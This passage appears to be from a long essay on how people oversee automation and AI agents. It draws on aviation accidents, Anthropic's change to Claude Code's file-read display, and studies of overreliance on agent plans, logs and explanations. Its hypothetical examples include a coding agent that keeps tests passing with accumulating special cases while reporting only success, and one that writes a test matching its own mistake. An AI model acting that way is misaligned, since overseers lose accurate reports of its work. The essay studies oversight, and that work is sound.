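The BEA also studied earlier cases in which A330s and similar A340s lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews also had unlinked sidesticks and did not crash, so the sidesticks do not by themselves turn such a failure into an accident. But the earlier flights stayed close to their intended paths, so they don't show how well a monitoring pilot would detect a prolonged wrong input.

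The monitoring pilot could not see the flying pilot's control inputs, and this probably mattered most just after he had asked for a descent. The flying pilot had agreed, and the nose had come down a little. If the monitoring pilot could have felt that the flying pilot was still pulling back, he would have had better evidence that the correction was not enough. The puzzle pairs had the same problem when a partner accepted an instruction and then placed the wrong piece.

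Linked sidesticks might also have helped him decide which instruments to believe. He seems to have doubted others after losing the airspeed readings, because he switched the source of his colleague's attitude information along with the source of the speed. A display that shows the nose too high could mean that the other pilot is pulling back on the stick, the air is turbulent, or the display is wrong. Feeling his own sidestick move would have made the first explanation much more likely.

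But the other pilot's inability to see the sidestick cannot explain why the flying pilot pulled back on it. The BEA suggests several reasons, including surprise, a fear of flying too fast, and little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computer then ignored its measurements of the wings' angle to the air. When he lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he responded by pulling up, which stopped the warning.

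The automation may have misled him in another way. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back several times. Shortly before the long stall warning, it returned in a mode that aimed for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither pilot called out the change, and the BEA thinks the flying pilot may have followed the bars without realising what they were now directing him to do. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods had found that even experienced airline pilots could lose track of which mode their automation was in and what it would do next, especially when it changed modes without a command from them.

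A clearer view of the other pilot's actions might have given the monitoring pilot a stronger reason to insist on a descent or take over during the first minute. It could have helped much less after that. The BEA thought that once the aircraft was falling with its wings at about 40 degrees to the air, only a very determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

### Partners who have to predict each other

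Woods also co-wrote *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), a broader account of how partners lose track of each other. The paper extends Clark's work on conversation to other things that people do together. It calls an activity joint if the partners intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does. Two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms are not engaged in a joint activity, because neither can respond to the other.

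To coordinate, partners must be able to predict each other, share enough common ground, and redirect each other when necessary. Klein and colleagues add that partners need a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to keep coordinating. Each partner commits to repairing common ground when it fails and to warning the others before giving up on the shared task.

They illustrate this with two drivers, Alice and Bob. Bob does not know the way home, so he follows Alice's car. If they never confirmed the arrangement, each can easily misread the other's actions. Bob might see Alice turn down several side streets, decide that she is lost, and stop following her. Or Bob might take a wrong turn, and Alice might conclude that he now knows the way and drive off. A direct agreement would oblige each to signal before leaving the other.

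Klein and colleagues also describe how common ground can break down without either partner noticing. One partner assumes the other knows something. The other doesn't know it, and doesn't realize there is anything to ask about, so he asks nothing. The first partner then takes his silence as confirmation.

Both cockpits had a version of this problem. On Air France 447, the flying pilot knew he was still pulling back, but had no particular reason to think his colleague needed telling. His colleague did not ask, perhaps because he thought his request for a descent had settled the matter. The captain came back having missed everything since the autopilot disconnected. The copilots told him that they had lost control and had "tried everything", but did not tell him what he most needed to know, that the nose had been too high for most of that time.

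On China Airlines 006, a relief flight engineer who came forward to help noticed that the aircraft was banking right and thought the captain was already correcting it. As far as the NTSB could establish, the captain did not know how far the aircraft had banked.

The account fits the autopilot less well, because the autopilot could not assume anything about what the captain knew. Its designers had to decide what he would need to know. From 10:13:43 it could no longer hold the wings level, and it kept turning the wheel as far as it could without warning the crew. A human partner who did this would have broken the Basic Compact. The captain could not predict the roll because he did not know that the autopilot could not correct any further.

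Klein and colleagues based their account on Clark's theory and on studies of relay races, driving in traffic and the coaching of high-school football teams. They did not test whether crews with a stronger compact have fewer accidents. The account is more useful for identifying what information a partner lacked than for estimating how much difference it would have made. On both flights, distraction, stress and unfamiliar failures could have overwhelmed the crews even if they had known more about what was happening to the controls.

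### From cockpits to AI agents

Like the autopilot in the China Airlines accident, an AI agent can keep producing acceptable results even as this becomes harder and harder. Suppose a coding agent keeps a program's tests passing by adding one special case after another. The user sees that the tests pass, just as the captain saw level wings. When the agent runs out of workarounds, the user takes over a program that is much harder to repair than it was an hour earlier. A report on the growing number of special cases would have helped the user more than another message that the tests had passed.

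Norman wanted automation to comment as a colleague would, but this remedy needs some adjustment for a language model. A model can easily produce such comments, but GPT-4.1 often reported a move by repeating the instruction, whether or not it had chosen the right piece. The position of the control wheel was better evidence because it was part of the correction itself. For an agent, the closest equivalent is the surrounding software's record of each command and changed file.

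More feedback can also make things worse. On Air France 447, a separate alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the long stall warning. The BEA thinks this noise may have kept the pilots from recognising the stall warning. An agent that reports every file it opens as prominently as a deleted database could similarly cause its user to miss the deletion. Norman's imaginary first officer would have spoken up when the corrections became unusual, without describing every small movement of the wheel.

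It is fairly easy to decide what counts as unusual for an autopilot, because the wheel has a single angle with a known limit and pilots learn what that angle should be. An AI agent may do hundreds of different things in a session, and no single number shows how close it is to failing.

Pilots also train together in simulators, divide the work into flying and monitoring, and have checklists and standard calls for many kinds of failure. These did not prevent the crash of Air France 447, whose copilots had never practised flying by hand or dealing with unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Most people who use an AI agent have not been trained to monitor one and have no standard call for "you are still doing what I asked you to stop". Often they don't clearly know what normal work looks like either.

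People who work with AI agents usually have more time than the pilots of Air France 447 had. The A330 left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, while the user of a coding agent can often stop it, read what it has done and undo the changes. Investigators recovered the plane's flight recorders almost two years after the crash, but a log of an agent's actions can be useful while the work is still going on, unless the agent has already sent, deleted or paid for something that its user cannot get back.

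## A coding agent that stopped listing the files it read

Many developers run Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, in a terminal, a window that displays only text. Until early 2026, the terminal showed the name of each file the agent read, so developers didn't need to look for it in the session log that Claude Code stores on their computer. Version 2.1.20 replaced the names with a count. Developers who objected explained in some detail how they had been using the names.

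### From file names to "Read 3 files"

Sawers (2026) reports in *Claude Code hid file-access data* that earlier versions listed each file on its own line, with its name and the number of lines the agent had read. The new version displayed a summary such as "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)", and users had to press a key to see the rest. It also shortened the display of searches to "Searched for 1 pattern".

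Sawers writes that the new display also gave less detail about modified files. Anthropic defended the simpler display as a way to direct attention to code changes and command output, which the display still showed. Anthropic's release notes describe the shortened lines only as groups of reads and searches. Of the nearly thirty changes listed for version 2.1.20, the only one about these lines was that they would use "Reading" during the work and "Read" afterwards. A developer who noticed that the file names were gone could not have learned from the notes that Anthropic had removed them on purpose.

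A developer who writes as Yoshi complained about the change in a blog post, and Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News. Cherny wrote that when Anthropic released the tool about a year earlier, the model could work for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. The newer Opus 4.6 often worked for minutes, hours or even days, he said, and a list of everything it did could overwhelm a terminal. Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for over a month, and Cherny said most users preferred it. He accepted that it had let some users down.

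Anthropic changed an existing setting, verbose mode, to list file paths without the model's reasoning text, and moved the fuller output to ctrl+o. It did not bring back the old default, but it later adjusted the default display, which since version 2.1.45 has shown the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line while the agent is working. Anthropic made further small changes in version 2.1.47, released on 18 February (Anthropic, 2026), two days after The Register reported on the dispute.

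The file name disappears again when the agent finishes reading. An unofficial patch, *Show File in Collapsed Read*, keeps up to three names in the summary line. If the agent has read more than three files, the line gives only the name of the last file and the number of others. Another developer built claude-devtools, a separate application. Sawers reports that it follows the session logs in real time and displays each read, search and edit.

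The information was therefore still available, but harder to come across. Someone who suspects nothing can still notice a file name in the terminal. If the name appears only after a keypress or in a log, users have to look for it, and they have little reason to look unless they already think something is wrong.

### What the names were for

A CTO who replied to Cherny works on a large codebase where files with "payment" or "onboarding" in their names may belong to unrelated parts of the business. At least once a day, an agent starts with the wrong files, which the CTO blames on writing requests too quickly. The CTO watches the first few file names and moves on to something else, often another agent, once the agent is looking in the right place. "I don't want verbose mode", the CTO wrote, asking only to see the names in the first three seconds.

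This is grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense. The request mentions payments, and the file the agent opens is evidence of which payments it took the request to mean. The developer can see this evidence before any code changes, much as a Lego builder's partner could see a block held over its spot before it was placed. But the builder waited for an answer, whereas an agent opens a file and carries on, so the developer has to notice the file name and interrupt if it is the wrong file.

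A count offers none of this. Another developer asked Cherny what anyone was supposed to do with the knowledge that the agent had read two files. The count shows that the agent is busy, and a very large number might suggest that it is lost, but "Read 2 files" looks the same whether the agent read the right files or the wrong ones.

The change was worse for a developer who uses a screen reader, software that reads the display aloud. Sighted users can skip text they don't need, but this developer has to listen to every line in order. The file names in the old display had been short enough to follow. Now the developer had to choose between a count that was no use and a verbose mode with far too much text. Cherny replied that the reworked verbose mode would give the file paths without the rest.

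Anthropic's case rests on another part of the catch rate, the chance that the user notices the evidence. Each extra line makes the others easier to miss. Agents also read many files that turn out not to matter, whereas their code changes stay in the program. A developer who stops the agent at every unfamiliar file name will interrupt a lot of good work. Similarly, people who could see GPT-4.1's board rejected more of its moves, both right and wrong.

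Developers who wanted the file names mostly worried that the display would not show them evidence, while Anthropic mostly worried that users would overlook the evidence it did show. Neither side offered a comparison of how many of the agent's mistakes people catch with each display, which is what it would take to settle the matter. Cherny's report that most users preferred the new version is weak evidence, since GPT-4.1's conversations also seemed smoother to people who could not see its mistakes. The complaints are weak evidence too, since developers who were happy with the change had less reason to join the discussion.

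Cherny, posting as bcherny, explained that Claude Code also hid the model's reasoning text because most people did not look at it, and that users could turn summaries of it back on. Futurism reports that some developers thought hiding it made the agent's workings even harder to see. One developer who replied to Cherny had often seen the model write that it needed to look at certain things and then not look at them. To catch that, a person needs to see both the reasoning text, which describes what the model plans to do, and the file names, which show what it read.

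### An agent reads the wrong settings

An invented example shows when each kind of evidence could expose a mistake. A shop's program has two settings files named payments.yaml. It uses config/payments.yaml, while legacy/payments.yaml is left over from a previous payment company. A developer asks Claude Code to make the program retry failed card payments as often as the settings allow. The agent reads the old file, which allows five attempts. The current file allows two, because the new payment company blocks a card after three failures.

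| Time | What the developer can see | Whether it reveals the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | The path legacy/payments.yaml | Yes, if she knows that the folder is out of date |
| 10 seconds | "Read 1 file" | No |
| 3 minutes | A code change that sets the limit to five | Only if she remembers that it should be two |
| 5 minutes | A new test, written by the agent, that passes | No, because the test also expects five |
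| 5 minutes | An older test, based on the current settings, that fails | Yes |
| Days after release | Complaints from customers with blocked cards | Yes, but their cards are already blocked |

The code change looks right because it follows correctly from the file the agent read. If the code loaded the limit from the old file, the path would appear in the code, and a careful reviewer might spot it. But the agent copied only the number, so nothing in the code shows where it came from. Even an honest report that the limit came from payments.yaml would not help, since both files have that name.

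The value of a passing test depends on where its expected answer came from. The agent's test compares the program with the agent's understanding of the request, so it can catch a coding mistake but not a misreading of the settings. The older test catches the misreading because someone else took the right answer from the right file. Without that test, the developer would have five passing attempts and no sign of a problem.

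With the adjusted display, she could see the name if she was watching at that moment. But Anthropic also fixed an overflow on narrow terminals by cutting off the start of this text. In a narrow enough window, she might see the end of the path, payments.yaml, without the folder that distinguishes the two files.

At ten seconds, she can correct the mistake in one sentence. At three minutes, she has to read the change, work out why five is wrong and ask for another version. If she accepts the change and then asks for a message that tells customers they have five attempts, she will have to correct the message too. After release, she can fix the program in a minute, but the fix won't unblock cards that are already blocked.

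Whether it is worth watching for the name depends on how often agents go wrong and how much time a late discovery wastes. The average time saved per task is

*p* × *q* × *L*

where *p* is the probability that the agent starts in the wrong place, *q* is the probability that a glance catches it, and *L* is the time lost if nobody catches it until later. Suppose that a glance takes 3 seconds and catches four out of five such mistakes, and that a late discovery wastes half an hour. If the agent starts in the wrong place once in 50 tasks, looking saves about 29 seconds per task. If it does so once in 1,000 tasks, looking saves 1.4 seconds, which is less than the glance takes.

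So the officer who sees a wrong turn every day and the user who hardly ever sees one can both be right about the display they want. Cherny expects the balance to move towards hiding more as models improve, though he wrote that they were not there yet. But his account of longer sessions points the other way, because an agent that works alone for hours has more time to build on a mistake. If a late discovery wastes five hours, the glance is worth about 14 seconds even when only one task in 1,000 starts wrong.

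### Approving a step and stopping a wrong turn

Claude Code can also ask its user for permission before it acts, but this would not have helped with the settings file. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent needs no permission to read or search files in its working folder, even in manual mode, where the user decides on requests. The first request would have been about the code change, which looked plausible. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, sessions now start in auto mode, where an automatic classifier decides most requests instead of the user. Because the classifier looks for risky actions, it is unlikely to block a change that puts a five in place of a two.

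Even when people do decide, they nearly always agree. In its March 2026 description of how it built auto mode, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of permission requests. This figure alone does not show that they were careless. If 93 percent of the requests were fine, users might have refused exactly the bad ones or refused at random, and nobody can tell without knowing which requests were bad.

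Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking each step in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong.

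Other explanations are possible. People who approve every step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, or the people who kept using the tool may have interrupted more from the start. Users also sometimes interrupt because they have changed their minds, not because the agent made a mistake.

When the agent has to ask before acting, an inattentive user causes a delay, because the agent does nothing until the user answers. But when the user has to intervene to stop it, the agent treats silence as permission to continue, and an inattentive user lets the mistake through. Klein and colleagues described the same problem between people, where one partner takes the other's silence as confirmation. Users also need something to react to, so the more they rely on intervening, the more they need a display that shows what the agent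 is doing, just as the captain of China Airlines 006 needed some sign of how hard his autopilot was working.

Some of Anthropic's recent changes help users see what they are deciding. According to Anthropic (2026), since 30 October 2026 users reviewing actions that Claude Code has blocked can no longer approve one they cannot read in full, for instance because the terminal is too short. Since 3 November, Claude Code has also shown a notice when auto mode's check gives no answer about an action by a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task. Previously the main view showed nothing. But both changes concern actions that need a decision, and the agent can read an outdated file without one.

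### Checking the result when nobody watches the work

Many developers do not try to watch what the agent does. beardyw (2026) posted The Register's report, *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, to Hacker News the day it appeared. One developer in the discussion thought the new display made sense for teams of agents that work alone for long stretches, where only the final output matters, but doubted that anyone could yet trust such a team to build the right thing.

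Others described how they check the output. One maintains established software and gives agents mostly tedious jobs, such as reorganising old tests or adding links to documentation. This developer tells the agents to write code that is easy to review, then reads it and uses automatic tools to find untested code and faulty links. Another works at a company where developers review an agent's proposed changes as they would a colleague's, send comments and accept the work when it is good enough.

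How well this works depends partly on how the agent writes. A third developer in beardyw's discussion asked two models to fix the same misunderstanding in a 50-line script. Claude changed as few lines as it could, and checking them was much easier than doing the work by hand. Gemini, Google's model, rearranged the whole script. Its version may have been fine, but checking it would have taken longer than writing the fix. This is one person's experience with one script, and others in the discussion complained about long-winded code from agents in general, but it illustrates how much the work of reviewing a code change can vary.

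Some software is also harder to test. A developer who had tried agents on firmware, the software built into devices, found the results unusable and said firmware is hard to test by standard methods. Another participant got extremely good results by having several agents review one another's work, provided the specification was correct. Someone else asked whether a specification is ever entirely correct. If the specification names the outdated settings file, every reviewing agent can confirm that the code matches the specification and still miss the error.

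In July 2026, Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, took this kind of work to a much larger scale, with one engineer overseeing about 50 workflows. If all 50 ran at once and each produced something worth a three-second glance every minute, the engineer would need 150 seconds of glances per minute. If each did so only every ten minutes, the glances would take 15 seconds per minute, but the engineer would still switch between unrelated pieces of work five times a minute. At that scale, one person can look into a few problems but cannot follow the steps, so checking has to rely mainly on automatic tests and a review of selected results.

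A port suits this way of working unusually well because it makes an existing program work in a new form, so engineers can run the same tests on both versions and compare the output. Like the Lego director, they have a finished model to check against. The retry limit was harder to check because no earlier version of the feature existed. A successful port is therefore good evidence that tests can replace watching when a reliable original exists, but much weaker evidence that they can do so for new features.

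Even with a port, the comparison covers only the inputs somebody tests. If the original program handles a rare kind of input correctly and no test includes it, the new version can get it wrong and still pass every test.

### What a flat revert rate leaves open

He et al. (July 2026) followed 802 developers whose output doubled. If developers review one another's changes, each has twice as many to read. Unless they spend more time on review, each change gets half as much attention.

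One way to check whether quality suffers is to measure how often developers revert, or undo, changes they had accepted. A flat revert rate is some reassurance, because the rate would have risen if many more changes had been breaking the program in obvious ways and developers had been finding the faults as reliably as before.

But the rate depends on how many changes are faulty and also on how many of the faults people find. If review gets thinner while faults become more common, the two effects can cancel out, as in this invented case:

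| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty changes among them | 5 | 20 |
| Faulty changes that developers find and revert | 4 | 8 |
| Revert rate | 4% | 4% |
| Faulty changes that remain | 1 | 12 |

The revert rate is the same in both columns, although the number of faulty changes left in the program has risen from one to twelve. We cannot tell from the rate alone whether quality held steady. Even if quality had held steady, twice as many changes would leave twice as many faults in the program.

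The revert rate also leaves out many of the faults that developers find. In the example with the blocked cards, the developer would probably replace the five with a two and keep the rest of the change, so the revert rate would not include the mistake. It also leaves out faults that take months to surface if the study ends first.

Reviewers could learn more by closely examining a random sample of accepted changes from before and after the increase. They would need enough time to look for faults that nobody had reported. For the agents' changes, they could use the session logs to see which files each agent had read, including legacy/payments.yaml in the shop's case.

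## Whether seeing an AI's plan and steps leads people to rely on it better

A session log may show that an agent read the wrong settings file, but the developer might still overlook it. She might also become suspicious of a file that was fine and reject good work. Researchers who run experiments on reliance try to measure both mistakes.

### Two people who each accept 82 outputs out of 100

Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, measured by the share of wrong outputs a person accepts. Underreliance is rejecting output that is right, measured by the share of right outputs a person rejects.

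Suppose an AI produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Maria and Tom each review all of them.

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 66 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 20 | 6 | 16 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 82% | 82% |
| Overreliance | 30% | 80% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 17.5% |

Tom accepts about four in five outputs whether they are right or wrong, which is no better than choosing at random. We can't tell him apart from Maria by overall acceptance rate. For the same reason, the 93 percent of permission requests that Claude Code's users approved doesn't show whether they approved the right ones.

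### Six errands for a planning agent

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people judge an AI agent's work better when they take part in it. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model. For each task, it wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one simulated action, such as buying currency or setting an alarm.

In an experiment by He and colleagues, 248 participants each oversaw an AI agent on six errands: two currency trades, a credit card payment, a television repair, some alarms, a pair of flights and a trip to Japan. The researchers chose three errands for which the agent's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. One group could edit the plans, another could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent carried out the plan, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. All participants said whether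 they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. Every group saw the plans, so the experiment tests the effect of taking part in planning or execution, not the effect of seeing a plan.

Seeing the plans did not help people tell good ones from bad ones. In the two groups that could not edit plans, people trusted flawed plans 87 percent of the time on average, the same rate as for correct plans.

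The flaw in the currency plan was easy to miss. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan had two main steps, logging in and carrying out the transactions, and listed both trades in detail under the second. But the agent turned each main step into a single action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The plan included everything in the request, so to spot the flaw, people had to remember from the tutorial that each main step produces only one action. In the two groups that could not edit the plan, 89 percent and 80 percent of people trusted it, and the agent failed every time.

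The table gives the share of errands that came out right in each group.

| Errand | Agent's plan | Neither | Approving actions | Editing plans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan fixed about one in ten currency tasks, but people also made some correct plans worse. Results on alarms were correct less often when people could edit the plan. Approving each action helped with the trip to Japan, where the agent had a good plan but tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. More than three quarters of the trips still came out wrong. Across all six tasks, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

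Taking part did not make people's trust more accurate either. In every group, people were right about only half of the plans and about 65 percent of the executions. Those who took part also found the work more demanding and felt less confident. One participant found the planning challenging and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

In the trust figures, He and colleagues counted trust in a flawed plan as a mistake even if the agent then completed the errand correctly. The agent made 78 percent of the credit card payments correctly in the group that could not intervene, so many people who trusted that plan were right about the outcome. This problem does not affect the currency errand. People who could not edit a plan also could not refuse it, so the figures measure what they believed about the plan, not whether they would have accepted it.

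A newer model would probably make both trades. But the same problem can arise with any plan that covers the whole request and leaves out a detail of how the agent will carry it out.

People had more doubts about the currency errand after the agent had acted. Only 52 percent of one group and 56 percent of the other trusted the execution, perhaps because some noticed that the agent had made just one trade. A record of what an agent has done may therefore be more useful than its plan.

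### Checking the agent's steps afterwards

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent displayed its steps and screenshots, yet ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three of the participants noticed.

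The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's steps. Participants caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 12 of 23 with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 15 of 23 with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. But several participants who accepted a wrong answer said they did so because the agent's process seemed sensible. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable", one wrote. A flowchart can show a sensible series of steps even when the agent has made a mistake in one of them.

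For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and linked each item to the relevant steps and screenshots. Participants judged 77 percent of answers correctly with the new interface and 73 percent with the ordinary one, which also showed every step. The published averages make it possible to work out where this small improvement came from:

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
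|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overreliance was 46 percent with both interfaces. People found errors faster with the new interface, but they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference in overreliance.

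Both interfaces showed the agent's steps, so the study did not measure how people would have done without them. Hiding the board in GPT-4.1's puzzles raised overreliance from 30 to 78 percent, but that result may not apply here, because a wrong puzzle piece is much easier to spot than an estimated ticket price in a long record of web pages.

A better layout may make such records easier to search. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compares a visual display of a coding agent's steps with the ordinary terminal output of OpenCode, another coding agent. Participants answered questions about ten recorded sessions, and the paper reports that they were faster and more accurate with the visual display. But for some questions they had to locate an error or find its cause, so they already knew there was one, unlike someone deciding whether to accept an agent's work.

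### Reading the model's reasons

The software that runs an agent can record its actions, but an explanation is more text from a model and may not match how the model reached its answer.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation. They showed five groups of 25 people answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They judged four right answers and four wrong ones.

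| What people saw with the problem | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 54.0% | 25.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 51.0% | 34.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 58.0% | 26.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 46.9% | 32.3% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning rejected far fewer right answers than people who saw only the answer, but accepted wrong answers equally often. A one-sided argument increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though only by about four points for wrong ones. These figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that reasoning texts make people accept more answers whether or not they are right.

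Arguments for and against the answer reduced overreliance the most, by about seven percentage points. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so the difference could easily be chance.

The researchers' main measure, which they call false trust, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It fell from 47 percent when people saw only the answer to 42 percent when they saw the full reasoning. It fell because people accepted more of the right answers, not because they became better at spotting wrong ones. Studies have to report overreliance and underreliance separately to show this difference.

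Sources may do more than explanations to help people spot wrong answers. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. When the model gave sources, people relied less on its wrong answers and more on its right ones. A reader can check an answer against a source the model did not write, much as a developer can open a file an agent has read. Kim and colleagues caution that irrelevant sources or broken links would presumably not help.

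### When more information hides a mistake

Showing people how a model works can also make them worse at catching its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction from features such as the number of bathrooms, and others saw only the prediction. The model made large mistakes on a few unusual apartments, and participants who could see how it worked were less likely to correct these mistakes.

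The researchers suspected information overload: people might have had too much to read to notice that an apartment was unusual and that they should doubt the prediction. In a fourth experiment, they pointed out the unusual features to some participants. Among those who did not get this help, people who could see the model's workings again corrected fewer of its large mistakes than people who could not. The researchers then reexamined their first two experiments and found that people had done worst with the version that displayed the most information. They had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence.

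People who supervise AI agents describe similar problems, though these studies did not repeat the apartment experiment. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent's written plan and its live actions side by side. Eight of them described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped or gave up on an agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it or it took too long to read. One worried that following it too closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

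The risk of overload is a reason to choose carefully what to show, which does not necessarily mean showing less. People who saw how the model calculated its prices had more to read but were not told that an apartment was unusual. A short note about the unusual feature would have directed their attention to where the model was likely to be wrong.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

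Accepting the right outputs is useful only if it leads to better results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments to find out whether people and AI systems do better together than apart. They measured the difference with a statistic called Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

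On average, the person and AI together did somewhat worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, covers only generative AI, draws on almost entirely different experiments, and reaches a similar result. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

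Maria and Tom can illustrate how both results can be true. Suppose that they redo everything they reject and that each gets 60 percent of their own work right. They both reject 18 outputs, so the number of right results out of 100 is

Maria: 76 + 0.6 × 18 = 86.8

Tom: 66 + 0.6 × 18 = 76.8

The AI alone would get 80 right, and Maria or Tom alone would get 60. Maria and the AI do better together than either would alone. Tom does much better with the AI than without it, but he would do better still if he accepted all of its outputs. He and Maria are equally good at the task and accept the same number of outputs, so the difference in their results comes entirely from which outputs they accept.

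*AutoAnalysis* reports larger improvements over people working alone in experiments where the AI gave explanations. The explanations may not have helped people catch errors, because when an AI is better than the person using it, anything that makes the person accept more of its output tends to improve the results. The link appeared only in the comparison with people working alone, and the researchers note that experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways. Combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better on both comparisons, but this too is only a correlation.

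Results varied widely between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular use of AI. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the numbers for *AutoAnalysis*. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a second AI agent check more, so some errors probably remain.

### When a view helps

Seeing an agent's work can help people catch an error only if the error shows up in what they see. A list of the pages an agent visited may not show that it never found a ticket price. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent could not find. But the researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist marked it as met. A display made this way can make people more confident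 in an error they are trying to catch.

People also need to recognise the error when they see it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent whose code was sometimes wrong but still passed the automatic checks. The programmers could read and run all the code, and the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects and handed in the other 43, an overreliance rate of 61 percent. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

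Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not related to success. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Careful checking probably explains part of the difference, but so does the time it took to make the repair.

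A visible failure seemed to make people check more carefully, but not for long. Programmers fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came right after one in which the automatic checks had failed, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Finally, people need enough time and a way to act. In He and colleagues' currency errand, participants who approved each action could have noticed that the agent was about to finish without selling the dollars. They could correct or replace the purchase of euros, but they could not add a second trade because they could no longer change the plan. No one in that group got a correct result. He and colleagues suggest letting people revise the plan while the agent carries it out, and showing them beforehand which action each step will produce.

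## Teammates who do not know how much AI their partner used

The participants in those experiments knew they were checking an AI's work, but people on a team often don't know when they are doing so. A teammate's code may not show which parts a language model wrote, and the person who has to build on it didn't see the teammate or the model at work.

### Student pairs and their guesses

*Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use* (Graf, Beinstingel and colleagues, 2026) reports on 103 pairs of students in an introductory programming course at a large European university, all majoring in other subjects. Each pair had a month to program a computer game with given functions. They attended two or three supervised sessions together and otherwise worked apart, sharing their code through GitHub, a website for storing and reviewing code. Each student could therefore see what their partner had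 contributed, but usually not how their partner had produced it. The students had chosen their own partners, and most already knew each other.

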